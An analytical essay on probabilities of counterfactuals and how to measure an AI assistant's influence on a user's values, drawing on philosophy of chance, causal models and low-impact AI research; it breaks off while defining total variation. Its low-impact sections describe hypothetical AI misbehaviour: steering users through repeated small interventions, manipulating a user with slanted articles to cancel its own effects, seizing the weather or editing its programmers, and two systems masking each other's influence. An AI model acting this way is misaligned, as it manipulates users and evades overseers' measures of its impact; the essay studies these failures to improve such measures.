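When we judge what would have happened, we should use the confidence we have today, and an example from Ernest Adams shows why. A box has two buttons, a and b, and a light that goes on if someone has pressed exactly one of them. The chance that someone pressed a is 1 in 1,000, and the chance that someone pressed b is, independently, 1 in a million. Before the light reacts, we should be 99.9 per cent sure that it will go on if someone pressed b, because probably nobody pressed a. Once it goes on, it is about 1,000 times more likely that someone pressed only a than only b. If someone pressed only a, pressing b as well would have kept the light off, so we should now be only about 0.1 per cent sure that the light would have gone on if someone had pressed b. In the same way, what Ines did with the assistant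 can be evidence about what she was like at 18, and so about how her life was likely to go without it.

Leitgeb himself holds that "if A were true, C would be" is true when the chance of C given A is very high. Hájek (2014), in *Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities*, objects that any threshold below 1 leads to the kind of contradiction that arose with the 1,000 users. Leitgeb can reply that such claims are only approximately true. Hájek said much the same for years but came to doubt it. The speed of light is approximately 300,000 kilometres per second because the two speeds are close, but a 0.99 chance of heads doesn't make a world close to one where the coin lands heads, since the coin might still land tails.

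Hájek also doubts that the possible outcomes of a counterfactual always have definite chances. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy" covers cases where Oswald missed, joined the Secret Service or was never born, and it is unclear whether any outcome has a definite chance across such a mixture. "If Ines had never had the assistant" has a similar problem until someone specifies a baseline.

Hájek challenges Edgington by asking in what sense these numbers are probabilities. Say you know that nobody tossed a certain fair die at noon. Edgington would give 5/6 to "if someone had tossed it, it would have landed above 1", but a bet on that result is worth nothing to you if it is called off when there was no toss. Probabilities normally guide bets, and this one could at most have guided someone betting before noon. The objection matters less for measuring the assistant's effect, because a researcher can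 compare 0.7 with 0.4 without claiming that either number is the probability that a counterfactual is true.

### Morgenbesser's coin

In a case from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, someone tosses a coin, and how it lands is a matter of objective chance. While it is in the air, you decline to bet on heads, and it lands heads. It seems obvious that if you had bet, you would have won. But the chance of heads was 0.5 when you declined, so the simple chance account gives this claim a probability of only 0.5. Ahmed, in *Out of the Closet*, writes that such cases matter because they appear to refute that account.

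In Edgington's version, her car breaks down on the way to the airport. She tells the mechanic that if she had caught her plane, she would be halfway to Paris by now. The mechanic, who has just heard on the radio that the plane crashed, replies that she would be dead. He seems to be right, even if the crash was a rare chance event. Edgington therefore amends the rule. We start from the chances before the antecedent, then add any later facts that bear on the outcome and that the antecedent would not have affected. If the plane had one chance in a million of crashing, her chance of dying on it starts at about one in a million and rises to nearly 1 when we add the crash.

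The amendment needs some repair. Hájek imagines that the plane crashed because it was overloaded. One more passenger would have made it slightly heavier, so the crash is not independent of her catching the plane. The rule therefore does not hold the crash fixed, even though the plane would surely still have crashed.

Some philosophers reject the intuition about the coin. Michael Slote replied that if you had bet, the coin might have come up differently. *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin* (Goodsell 2021) describes an unwelcome consequence of this reply. Suppose your rival wins a lottery at odds of a million to one, and you could have scratched your nose a moment before the draw. Slote seems committed to saying that if you had scratched it, your rival would almost certainly have lost.

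Loewenstein, in *Morgenbesser's Coin*, nevertheless thinks Slote was right. To evaluate a counterfactual, we go back to just before the antecedent, make the smallest change that brings it about, and let events unfold. A coin governed by chance then has a 0.5 chance of landing tails again, even though your bet doesn't influence it. Loewenstein suggests that the opposite intuition comes from ordinary life, where chance seldom plays a visible part. A basketball throw with a 99.9 per cent chance of going in would almost certainly have gone in again whatever a spectator did, so we get used to thinking that irrelevant changes don't affect results.

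Goodsell's argument against the intuition uses infinitely many coins, all of which land heads by coincidence. If all the coins except one, coin A, had landed in a normal pattern, with infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails, it seems that coin A would still have landed heads, because no coin affects any other. But adding one coin can't change whether there are infinitely many heads or tails, so the others land in a normal pattern exactly when all the coins do. And if all the coins had landed in a normal pattern, coin A seems about as likely to have landed tails as heads. We have now given two different answers to logically equivalent suppositions. We also can't say that every coin would still have landed heads, because a normal pattern includes infinitely many tails.

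One could resist the argument by denying that logically equivalent suppositions have the same consequences, though most theories of counterfactuals assume they do. The argument also depends on there being infinitely many coins. With finitely many, a single coin can determine whether the pattern holds, so the two suppositions are no longer equivalent. Goodsell has shown that the intuition must have exceptions, but people can probably still rely on it for lotteries and goalkeepers.

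### What a life without the assistant would leave alone

If Loewenstein is right, the answer is just Ines's chances at 18, and no later chance event can make it more precise. If Morgenbesser's intuition is right, we may hold fixed every later chance event that removing the assistant would not have affected. How much more precise this makes the answer depends on how many such events there are.

Many chance events stay the same in the first week. A lottery draw in another city, for example, happens exactly as it did in the original life. But if small disturbances spread through the weather to strangers' lives, such events soon change too. A year later, the lottery machine starts half a second earlier, and the balls bounce differently.

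A case Loewenstein discusses suggests that the draw is affected even though each ball has the same chance as before. Susan pressed the button that tossed a coin, and it landed heads. If Lucky had pressed it instead, the chance of heads would still have been 0.5. But a rule that keeps only what the antecedent leaves alone doesn't keep this result, because the antecedent changes how the toss came about. Sensitive dependence also changes how nearly every draw, meeting and accident in Ines's later life comes about. Many of those events would not take place at all, so there would be no result to keep.

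Two invented rates show how quickly the rule could stop applying to most events. If removing the assistant affects 2 per cent of the still unaffected events each year, 64 per cent remain unaffected after 22 years. If it affects 20 per cent a year, less than 1 per cent remain unaffected. Some events, such as the decay of a particle near Jupiter, are never affected, but they have no bearing on how she feels about strangers.

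So if Ines's values are sensitive to small events, Edgington's amended rule gives almost the same answer about her at 40 as the chances at 18 did. If small events hardly matter and her chance of being at −1 was already close to 1, the rule adds little. It helps most in between, when her values depend on a few large chance events that her habits couldn't influence. Suppose a war abroad broke out by chance when she was 30 and brought refugees to her town. If we may assume the war would have broken out anyway, we can ask how she would have responded to it without the assistant.

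### Running a life again with the same noise

Statistics and machine learning have a formal version of the same idea. In a *structural causal model*, an equation determines each variable from its causes and a *noise* term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. All the randomness is in the noise terms, so once we know their values, we can use the equations to work out every other variable.

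*Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* applies this to Morgenbesser's coin. Let B be 1 if you bet on heads and 0 if you don't, H be 1 if the coin lands heads, and W be 1 if you win, so that W = B × H. You didn't bet and the coin landed heads, so B = 0 and H = 1. If we change B to 1 and keep H at 1, then W = 1, and you win. The coin's result stays the same because B does not appear in any equation for H. The account discussed there, which Gallow (2022) defends in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, also keeps fixed whatever doesn't causally depend on the choice.

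When nobody has observed the noise directly, calculating a counterfactual takes three steps. Suppose Ines's leaning towards strangers, on a continuous scale, follows this rule:

leaning next year = 0.8 × leaning this year + 0.3 if she has the assistant + noise

She starts at 0 and has the assistant. Her leaning is 0.5 after one year and 0.4 after two.

1. *Abduction* means working out the noise from what happened. In the first year it was 0.5 − 0 − 0.3 = 0.2. In the second it was 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.3.
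2. *Action* means changing the policy. Here we delete the 0.3 for the assistant.
3. *Prediction* means running the model forward with the same noise. Her leaning is 0.2 after one year, and 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.14 after two.

According to this model, the assistant raised her leaning by 0.54 after two years, changing it from negative to positive. The answer is exact because we assumed the equation was exactly right and the noise term stands for the same events in both lives. If the −0.3 was a quarrel with a colleague, the calculation includes that quarrel in both lives, even though she may never have met him in the other one.

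### Models that agree on every probability

The probabilities alone don't determine which noise the two lives share. Suppose Ines has a 0.5 chance of being at +1 whether or not she has the assistant. In a *steady* model, a hidden coin decides her score, with heads giving +1 and tails −1 in both lives. In a *reversing* model, heads gives +1 with the assistant and −1 without it, and tails does the opposite. Both models predict that half the people in each group of any trial will be at +1. But Ines has the assistant and is at +1, so in either model the coin landed heads. In the steady model she would have been at +1 without the assistant too, while in the reversing model she would have been at −1, which means the assistant moved her by 2 points.

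*Counterfactuals thick and thin*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point with a guessing game. You guess heads and the coin lands tails. If you had guessed tails, the coin would presumably still have landed tails. But we could also describe the game by your guess and whether it differs from the coin. If we change the guess to tails and keep the difference, the coin would have landed heads. We know enough about coins to reject that answer, but nobody knows as much about what produces a person's values, so the reversing model is harder to dismiss there.

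Chances of 0.7 and 0.4 are compatible with a range of answers. The table shows the steady and reversing models in the most extreme forms those chances allow.

| | Steady | Reversing |
|---|---|---|
| +1 in both lives | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| +1 only with the assistant | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| +1 only without the assistant | 0 | 0.3 |
| −1 in both lives | 0.3 | 0 |
| Chance of +1 with the assistant | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Chance of +1 without it | 0.4 | 0.4 |
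| If she is at +1 with it, chance that she would have been at −1 without it | 0.43 | 0.86 |

The last row comes from dividing 0.3 and 0.6 by 0.7. Even an arbitrarily large trial could confirm the 0.7 and the 0.4 without ruling out any value between 0.43 and 0.86. Each column pairs runs under one policy with runs under another. A rule for pairing them is called a *coupling*, and some measures of the distance between distributions also use couplings.

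### When the system is chaotic

In *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails*, Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2025) tested how well the three steps work when we know the right equations. They simulated two chaotic systems, Lorenz and Rössler, and logistic growth, in which a quantity rises and levels off. They added noise to both the motion and the observations, then tried to recover the hidden path and the noise by running many simulated copies and giving more weight to those that matched the observations.

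Next they asked what would have happened from a slightly different start. In the two chaotic systems they moved one coordinate by 0.0001, and ran the model forward with the noise they had inferred. They did this with the true parameters (the fixed numbers in the equations), with their best estimates of them, and with values drawn at random from the range that the observations left plausible. For the Lorenz system, the calculated paths left the reference path at about these points:

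| Parameters | Step at which the paths separate |
|---|---|
| True values | 500 |
| Best estimates | 300 |
| Values drawn from the plausible range | 10 |

Yet the method recovered the *actual* path well, because new observations kept correcting its estimate. There are no observations of the other path. Similarly, a biographer with Ines's diaries could follow her actual views closely for 22 years and still be unable to say how they would have developed without the assistant. An accurate account of someone's actual life is therefore little evidence that an account of the other life is accurate.

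The researchers shifted the starting value of a logistic growth model by 10, and the calculated paths stayed close to the reference even with estimated parameters. With randomly drawn parameters, the paths spread out but stayed within acceptable limits, because the system settles into a stable state by about step 1,000. If a person's values return to a baseline, as survey panels suggest they mostly do in adulthood, they may be more like this system than like Lorenz's.

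The reference path is the counterfactual run without noise. Noise pushes a chaotic system off course, so even someone who had recovered the noise perfectly would eventually leave that path. The figure of 500 steps therefore reflects more than the error in recovering the noise. The drop from 500 to 300 and then to 10 is more informative, because only the treatment of the parameters differs.

### When the two lives no longer overlap

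Even without chaos, what happened to Ines can become uninformative about her other life. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, studied *Markov decision processes*, which are models where the current state and the action someone takes determine the probabilities of the next state. A common way to calculate counterfactuals in them is the *Gumbel-max* model. At each step, the model gives every possible next state a random score and adds the logarithm of that state's probability. The state with the highest total happens. The random scores are the noise, and they stay the same in the other life.

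Suppose that at 30 Ines works for a charity that will either promote her or let her go, and it promotes her. We learn that "promoted at the charity" probably had a high random score and "let go by the charity" a low one. In the other life she works in a bank, where the possible next states are "promoted at the bank" and "let go by the bank". We have learned nothing about their scores, because neither could have happened in her actual life, so her chances at the bank are the same as if we had never observed her. Kazemi and colleagues proved this for any two situations whose possible next states don't overlap. For that step, the counterfactual about Ines is therefore only a forecast for anyone in her position at the bank.

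One person's record becomes less helpful as the change we ask about gets larger. One method keeps counterfactuals tied to the individual by searching only paths on which the observed history still matters at least once within a given number of steps. In one test, a simulated agent had to cross a small grid and fell into a dangerous square at the third step. When the limit was six steps or fewer, the method found no better path than the observed one, because every permitted path led back to the dangerous square. With a limit of seven, it found a path to the goal. In a model of patients with sepsis, avoiding a catastrophic outcome usually meant changing the first few treatments, which led far away from the observed history.

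Whether two lives overlap also depends on how finely we describe them. If a state includes Ines's employer, her friends and the date, the lives may stop overlapping within weeks. If a state is only −1 or +1, the lives always overlap, and her actual score always seems informative about the other life. With chances of 0.7 and 0.4, the Gumbel-max model gives the steady column of the table. This follows from a property called *counterfactual stability*, which means that an outcome changes only if the new policy makes some other outcome relatively more likely. Removing the assistant makes −1 relatively more likely, so nobody who was at −1 with it would have been at +1 without it. Counterfactual stability is an assumption about people, and other assumptions fit the same probabilities equally well.

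Later work doesn't commit to one model. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) calculate the lowest and highest answers that any causal model could give while matching the known probabilities. In one of their examples, a process moved from state 0 to state 1, when its chances of moving to states 0, 1 and 2 were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Had it started in state 1 instead, the ordinary chances would have been 0.4 for state 0 and 0.6 for state 2. The observed move had a chance of 0.4, and a causal model can pair all or none of that 0.4 with a move to state 0. The counterfactual probability of state 0 can therefore be anything from 0 to 1, while the Gumbel-max model gives 0.35.

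The range shrinks to a single number, 0.4, if we add counterfactual stability and a further assumption that the paper calls *counterfactual monotonicity*. Monotonicity requires, in part, that an outcome that could have happened but didn't must not become more likely in the other life. States 0 and 2 were both possible and neither happened, so their probabilities can't rise above 0.4 and 0.6 respectively. Since those limits add up to 1, the probabilities can't fall below them either. Monotonicity is a reasonable assumption, but the single number depends entirely on it.

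In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) extend the method to cases where the probabilities themselves are estimated from limited data. They also show that neither assumption constrains the counterfactual when the possible next states don't overlap. Suppose Ines had a 0.5 chance of promotion at the charity and a 0.4 chance at the bank. Given that she was promoted at the charity, her counterfactual chance at the bank could be anything from 0 to 0.8. The Gumbel-max answer is one value in this range. It leaves the chance at 0.4, as if her promotion at the charity made no difference. But the chance could be higher, perhaps because the same unmeasured energy would have got her promoted in both places.

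Even narrow ranges of probability become wide over many steps. Suppose that without the assistant Ines starts at −1, and that her counterfactual chance of staying there each year is between 0.9 and 0.99, whatever happened the year before. After 22 years, her chance of never having left −1 could be anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.80.

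## Changing a life without changing its odds

If an oracle could show us Ines's life without the assistant in full, we would no longer have to guess which chance events the two lives share. If she was at −1 at age 40 in that life and at +1 in her actual one, we would know that the assistant had made a difference of 2 points. But we still wouldn't know whether it had made her more likely to move towards +1, because anything that made her miss a train at 22 could have had the same result.

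The oracle can also compare two versions of the assistant that differ only in the colour of the icon on Ines's phone. She takes half a second longer to find a green icon than a blue one. If lives are sensitive enough to small events, that half second can change everything that follows, and the oracle may again report a difference of 2 points. Yet nobody would say that the company had manipulated her by choosing green.

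### The butterfly and the tornado

Park analyses a case with the same structure. A butterfly flaps its wings in Brazil, and a month later a tornado strikes Texas. If the butterfly had not flapped its wings and everything else had been the same, there would very probably have been no tornado. Yet the tornado was equally probable with or without the flap. Park resolves this apparent contradiction by distinguishing exact states from broad events.

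An exact state of the atmosphere gives the position and motion of every particle. A broad event, such as a flap or a tornado, covers a vast number of exact states. Park assumes a world without chance, where each exact state leads to only one later state. The probability of a tornado given a flap is then the proportion of the exact states covered by the flap that lead to a tornado.

Repeating a simple rule for numbers shows what happens to such proportions over time. The rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and 0.6 becomes 0.2. A starting number below 0.1 counts as a flap, one from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as no flap, and a result of 0.5 or more counts as a tornado. The table gives the proportion of starting numbers in each range that lead to a tornado.

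| Steps | Given a flap | Given no flap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.563 |
| 6 | 0.469 | 0.516 |
| 8 | 0.492 | 0.504 |
| 10 | 0.498 | 0.501 |

The flap greatly changes the odds of a tornado after two steps, but barely changes them after ten. Each doubling makes the range of possible numbers twice as wide, and dropping the whole-number part puts them back between 0 and 1. Eventually the possible numbers are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, with or without the flap. The exact starting number still affects whether there is a tornado. After ten steps, 0.05 has become 0.2, which means no tornado, while 0.0505 has become 0.712, which means there is one.

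A system is *mixing* if this happens for every pair of broad events A and B. As the time t between them grows,

probability of B at time t, given A at time 0 → overall probability of B

The usual illustration is a drop of ink in a glass of water. Wherever the drop lands, the ink ends up spread through the whole glass.

Suppose we hold the rest of the atmosphere in its exact state and vary only what the butterfly does. Say 1 in 10,000 of the ways it could have flapped lead to a tornado, and about the same proportion of the ways it could have stayed still. Without the flap, there would have been only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a tornado at that place and time, so the actual one very probably would not have happened. But before the event, someone who wanted to prevent tornadoes would have had no reason to catch the butterfly. Changing almost any broad event in the distant past can likewise change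 what happens later while leaving the odds about the same.

Mixing alone doesn't guarantee this. Holding the background fixed leaves only a thin slice of the possible states, and some thin slices shrink over time instead of spreading out. Park replies that if changing only the flap can change whether there is a tornado, the slice can't be one that shrinks.

The odds can also stay the same because an event makes no difference. If a man sneezes in London just before the tornado touches down in Texas, the tornado was coming whether or not he sneezed, so the sneeze doesn't change its probability. A comparison of odds rates both the sneeze and the flap at zero, although only the flap made a difference to what happened. In the same way, it can't distinguish a policy that leaves Ines's life as it was from one that reshuffles it completely. That seems acceptable in a measure of influence on her values,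 since neither policy favours one score over the other, but Ines might well care which she got.

The flap caused the tornado if a cause is anything without which the effect would not have happened, but not if a cause must make its effect more probable. Park thinks the ordinary meaning of "cause" doesn't settle whether the flap was a cause, because the two conditions usually go together outside chaotic systems.

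### The argument for comparing probabilities

The case for comparing distributions applies this reasoning to lives:

1. Almost any difference between two AI policies, however trivial, eventually changes the details of most lives.
2. If people's values depend on those details, a path-by-path comparison gives trivial and manipulative policies similar scores.
3. A useful measure has to tell trivial policies from manipulative ones.
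4. A comparison of probabilities does this, because a trivial policy leaves the odds alone and a manipulative one changes them.

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) gives an example that supports the first premise. Lifting a finger now can affect the weather in ways that delay a conception by a few seconds. A child with different genes is then born, and the world's future changes. The first premise is only about details such as who exists and who meets whom, which is why the second premise has to be conditional.

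Some invented numbers illustrate the second premise. Under the baseline, a plain assistant with a blue icon, Ines has a 0.4 chance of being at +1 at age 40. We compare this with three other versions, and assume that her life has mixed so thoroughly that her scores under any two versions are independent.

| Version | Chance of +1 | Chance that the two lives differ | Average gap in points | Change in the chance of +1 |
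|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green icon | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Promotes +1 | 0.7 | 0.54 | 1.08 | +0.3 |
| Promotes −1 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.84 | −0.3 |

The average gap makes the version that promotes +1 look hardly worse than a green icon, and the version that promotes −1 look better than one. Most baseline lives end at −1, so a policy that pushes nearly everyone there makes the paired lives agree more often. If the baseline chance were 0.5, the average gap would be exactly 1 point for every policy, including one that put every user at +1.

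Keeping the signs, so that moves in opposite directions cancel out, would fix this. The green icon would then get 0 and the version that promotes +1 would get 0.6. But this signed average doesn't depend on how we pair the lives. It is twice the difference between 0.7 and 0.4, so anyone who uses it is already comparing probabilities. When lives are chaotic, a trivial change scores zero if we estimate the odds under each policy and then subtract, but not if we subtract one life from another, ignore the sign, and then average.

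Complete independence between the two lives is an extreme assumption. At the other extreme, small events would never affect Ines's values, so the green icon would change nobody's score and a path-by-path comparison would correctly give it 0. The evidence suggests something in between. Identical twins seem to end on opposite sides about one time in three. If two lives that differed only in the colour of an icon did so equally often, the green icon would get about 0.67 points. The true figure is probably lower, since twins also differ because of large events. A comparison of probabilities gives the green icon 0 however sensitive Ines's values are to small events, as long as the icon doesn't favour either score.

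The fourth premise is plausible because manipulating people means steering them towards something, and nobody can steer with a change that leaves the odds unchanged. As Park puts it, large-scale changes in a chaotic system only "reshuffle an already shuffled deck" in the long run. An AI system that could calculate which half-second delay would send Ines to +1 could steer her using only trivial delays, but this is only an apparent exception, because the system's policy would be the rule "always choose the delay that leads to +1". Under that rule, her chance of being at +1 would be close to 1, so the comparison would detect the steering.

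Steering is easier for a system that can act repeatedly. According to a comment on a LessWrong discussion, *superintelligence is not omniscience*, it is very hard to produce a chosen result with a single small intervention in a chaotic system if other agents behave unpredictably, but much more feasible if one can keep checking back and intervening again. Unlike the colour of an icon, an assistant that talks to Ines every day can do this.

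### Low-impact AI

Researchers in AI safety arrived at the same idea while working on a different problem. They wanted a powerful AI system to do a task, such as making paperclips, without large side effects. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed to subtract a penalty for the system's impact from its score:

score = success at the task − μ × impact

The number μ sets how heavily impact counts. Impact is measured by comparing the world in which the system is on with the world in which it never started. In the imagined setup, the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so each world has a definite probability.

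But everything the system does changes the world in some way. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI system makes breakfast on the day of a very close election. A capricious voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins. They don't think this should count as high impact, because all sorts of minor things could have swung such a close election. They judge impact by what someone could have predicted beforehand. If Alice had a 0.5 chance of winning with either breakfast, the apricots had no impact. But if the system knew that apricots would win her the election, serving them had a large impact, even though the breakfast and the result are the same.

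Armstrong and Levinstein group worlds by the values of millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They define impact as the largest difference that the system makes to the probability of any group. This grouping, called *coarse-graining*, is necessary because any exact world that contains the working system has a probability of zero if the system never starts, so the two distributions over exact worlds would not overlap. The same is true for Ines, because no exact life with the assistant is also a life without it. We can only compare groups of lives, such as all those in which she is at +1 at age 40.

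Someone has to choose the groups, and the choice depends on what people care about. Naiff and Goel describe an AI system that calculates its actions will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human being would be trivial by comparison. The AI researcher Victoria Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and neutral about values. For Ines, we have already chosen to look at her values, but we still have to decide which differences between them count. If the only groups are −1 and +1, an assistant that replaced her religious reasons for her score with nationalist ones, without changing the score, would appear to have had no effect.

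Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest measuring impact by how hard it is to detect. If someone lived in nineteenth-century London and nobody today could tell from all the surviving evidence whether that person existed, the person probably had very little impact. The same measure can be applied to assistants. If the chance of a user ending up at +1 is 0.7 with the version that promotes +1 and 0.4 with the plain version, each user at +1 is evidence for the first version and each user at −1 is evidence against it. After looking at a dozen or so of the first version's users, a researcher would typically have evidence favouring it over the plain one by about 10 to 1. The researcher could not tell from any number of users' scores whether the icon was green.

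*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) puts a distribution to practical use in a set of game levels based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid come alive or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An AI agent moves around the grid, adding or removing live cells to complete a task, and can easily wreck other patterns on the way. Some levels also contain cells that create new life at random. Such a level has no single state it would have been in without the agent, so Wainwright and Eckersley used a distribution of states as the baseline. They ran each level for 1,000 further steps, once after the agent had acted and once as if it never had, and compared how often each type of cell occupied each square.

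This method doesn't remove all random variation. In levels with random elements, two baseline samples of 1,000 states differed by roughly 10 per cent of the average number of randomly changing cells. This error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, while the gap between two chaotic runs doesn't shrink with more sampling. The method also lets one long run be used in place of many separate runs, which works on a small board where patterns either settle down or keep regrowing. Nobody could estimate Ines's odds by watching her for longer, because her life doesn't keep returning to the same states.

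Wainwright and Eckersley used the distribution only to test agents, not to train them, so that an agent couldn't simply learn to pass the test. Two years later, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explained why penalties based on a single path cause problems in training. In a chaotic environment, every action leads to a very different state from doing nothing, so an agent under a heavy penalty does nothing, while one under a light penalty may cause serious harm. Coarse-graining alone doesn't solve this, because chaos can also affect broad features, such as whether it rains. They suggested comparing the probability of each state given the agent's actions with its probability given the baseline actions, averaging over every disturbance that doesn't come from the agent. They called this approach promising but knew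 of no penalty that worked this way at the time.

It is easy to go back to comparing paths by accident. Naiff and Goel agree that only predictable impact should count, and they treat the baseline state as random. But their example formula averages the gaps between the state the agent reaches and each possible baseline state. If Ines is at +1 and her baseline chance of +1 is 0.4, the formula gives 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points, even if the policies differ only in the colour of an icon.

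### Cancelling side effects

If an AI system loses points whenever the world departs from one particular alternative, it has a reason to recreate that alternative. Arbital's page *Low impact* describes how such a system might take control of the weather, edit its programmers so that they do what they would have done anyway, or spread across galaxies to keep everything in its expected place. Wainwright and Eckersley give a small example from SafeLife, where they trained some agents with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from the start of the level. They report that in an otherwise empty region, such an agent would destroy the cells that create new life rather than let them do so.

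An assistant with a path-based penalty could have a similar incentive. If it believed that Ines would have ended at −1 in her other life because she caught a certain train, it could reduce its penalty by persuading her to move to −1. The penalty would then reward the kind of manipulation it was supposed to prevent.

Comparing probabilities removes part of this incentive. A side effect that leaves the odds of every broad outcome unchanged adds nothing to the penalty, so the system has no reason to cancel it. Taking control of the weather would also change the odds of many things, which would increase the penalty. But the system still has an incentive to cancel changes in the odds when it can foresee them. Suppose the assistant answers a question honestly and predicts that its answer will raise Ines's chance of being at +1 from 0.4 to 0.5. It could bring her chance back to 0.4 by showing her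 slanted articles for the other side. Arbital gives the example of an AI system that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate constant.

Systems that can predict more will find more effects to cancel. Armstrong and Levinstein note that chaotic events are hard for a system to predict, which helps to separate accidental effects from deliberate ones. But Lindner and colleagues don't want to limit a system's ability to predict, because the system also needs that ability to avoid doing harm. Cancelling is a good reason to be wary of using a comparison of distributions as a training penalty. Cancelling matters less if researchers use the comparison only to find out what an existing assistant does to people, provided nobody trains the assistant to do well on it.

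Arbital raises another objection, that counting only foreseeable effects might permit someone to release a poison as long as they don't know who will be hurt. Whether it does depends partly on whether we assess the effects on each person separately or on the whole population. Suppose the poison kills 100 people at random in a city of a million. Each resident's risk of death rises by only 0.0001, but the expected number of deaths rises by 100. If we compared outcomes one resident at a time, we would see almost none of the harm that is clear in the total. The same is true of an assistant that slightly changes the odds for each of millions of users.

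The objection is stronger if whoever releases the poison doesn't know that it is poisonous. If an AI system's estimates left out its effect on people's values, then by those estimates it would have no effect on them. So the probabilities have to be objective chances, or at least the best estimates available to anyone, rather than the system's own.

Two systems can also make each other's influence hard to detect. Arbital describes two AI systems that share a task, either of which would take over the other's part if it stopped. Each can truthfully report that the result would have been almost the same without it. If Ines would otherwise have used a rival product that promoted +1 just as strongly, removing either product alone would leave her chance at 0.7, even though together they raise it from 0.4. Comparing distributions doesn't help here because the problem is the baseline. A regulator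 would have to compare the present situation with one in which neither product promotes +1.

### Influences that last

Mixing also creates a problem for the argument. In a fully mixing system, every early influence on the odds eventually fades, including a manipulative one. If Ines's values were like that, an assistant that manipulated her at 18 and then disappeared would get the same score as a green icon once she was old enough. Its effect on the odds can last only if some part of her life doesn't mix or the assistant keeps manipulating her.

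The table compares four ways an assistant could raise her chance of being at +1. In the first three, the assistant pushes once at 18 and raises her chance by 0.3.

| What happens after 18 | Difference in her chance of +1 at 40 |
|---|---|
| One push, and the difference shrinks by 20 per cent a year | 0.002 |
| One push, and the difference shrinks by 2 per cent a year | 0.19 |
| One push, into a community that she never leaves | 0.3 |
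| A push every year, so that her odds settle at 0.7 instead of 0.4 | 0.3 |

The second row could describe a habit, such as reading only one kind of news. The third could describe an institution, such as a religious order, or an irreversible choice, such as emigrating or breaking permanently with her family. If she joins a religious order, her opinions may still vary from year to year, but around a different average.

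The last row, in which Ines uses an assistant every day for 22 years, is more like a change in climate than a butterfly's flap. Park points out that the long-run odds of different kinds of weather change with the seasons and the chemistry of the atmosphere. A lasting change in these conditions can alter the odds of a tornado for as long as it continues, while a butterfly's flap has no lasting effect on those odds.

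Some SafeLife levels test for this difference. A chaotic yellow pattern and a fragile green one lie between the agent and the exit. If the agent walks through the yellow pattern, the pattern soon regrows and no sign of the agent remains, but the green pattern does not recover. The immediate damage is similar, so an agent has to look well ahead to see which pattern to avoid.

Human values clearly do not mix fully over a few decades, since adults' survey answers tend to return to a personal baseline and the 1969 draft lottery left traces into the 1990s. The argument for comparing distributions is therefore less dramatic than the butterfly suggests. If values mix slowly, small events probably reverse them less often, and a path-by-path comparison is less misleading than in the green icon example. But the effect of a real push also lasts longer, so comparing probabilities can reveal more. The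 argument is strongest if the details of a life mix quickly and the person's general outlook does not. The evidence on chance encounters and stable attitudes fits that description fairly well.

An influence that fades may still have mattered while it lasted. If a push raised Ines's chance of being at +1 from age 18 to 25 and then wore off, it could still have affected her choice of career and her votes in several elections. Her odds at 40 would not reflect the push, but a comparison of the probabilities of whole value trajectories would.

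## Ways to measure the gap between two distributions of lives

Even if we knew the probability of every life Ines could lead, with and without the assistant, we would still need a rule for turning the difference into a number. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) reviews ten such rules and shows that how fast two distributions seem to approach each other can depend strongly on the rule. In Ines's case, an assistant that changes every user's values can appear to have no effect under some rules but not others.

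### Three policies and six measures

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that under the baseline Ines ends at +1 or −1 at age 40 with a probability of 0.5 each. Suppose also that a score of 0 is possible, halfway between putting her own community first and giving strangers equal weight. We compare three policies with this baseline:

- Policy A only reshuffles small events, like the colour of the icon on her phone. Her chances are still 0.5 and 0.5.
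- Policy B persuades. Her chance of being at +1 rises to 0.8, and her chance of being at −1 falls to 0.2.
- Policy C steers every user to the same compromise, so Ines is certain to end at 0.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between averages | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Total variation | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Energy distance | 0 | 0.36 | 1 |
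| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0 | 0.19 | infinite |
| Expected distance between independent lives | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the formulas, X is Ines's score in a random life under the policy, and Y is her score in a random life under the baseline. P(s) and Q(s) are the probabilities of a score s under the policy and the baseline, respectively. E is the average over all the lives she could lead.

The *distance between averages* is the simplest measure:

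|E[X] − E[Y]|

Her average score under the baseline is 0, because the lives at +1 and −1 cancel out. Under policy B it is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Under policy C it is 0 again, so this measure gives policy C the same result as policy A, although no life under policy C ends where a baseline life does. The problem can't arise when +1 and −1 are the only possible scores, because the average then determines both probabilities.

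*Total variation* adds up the differences in probability and halves the sum:

½ × Σ |P(s) − Q(s)|

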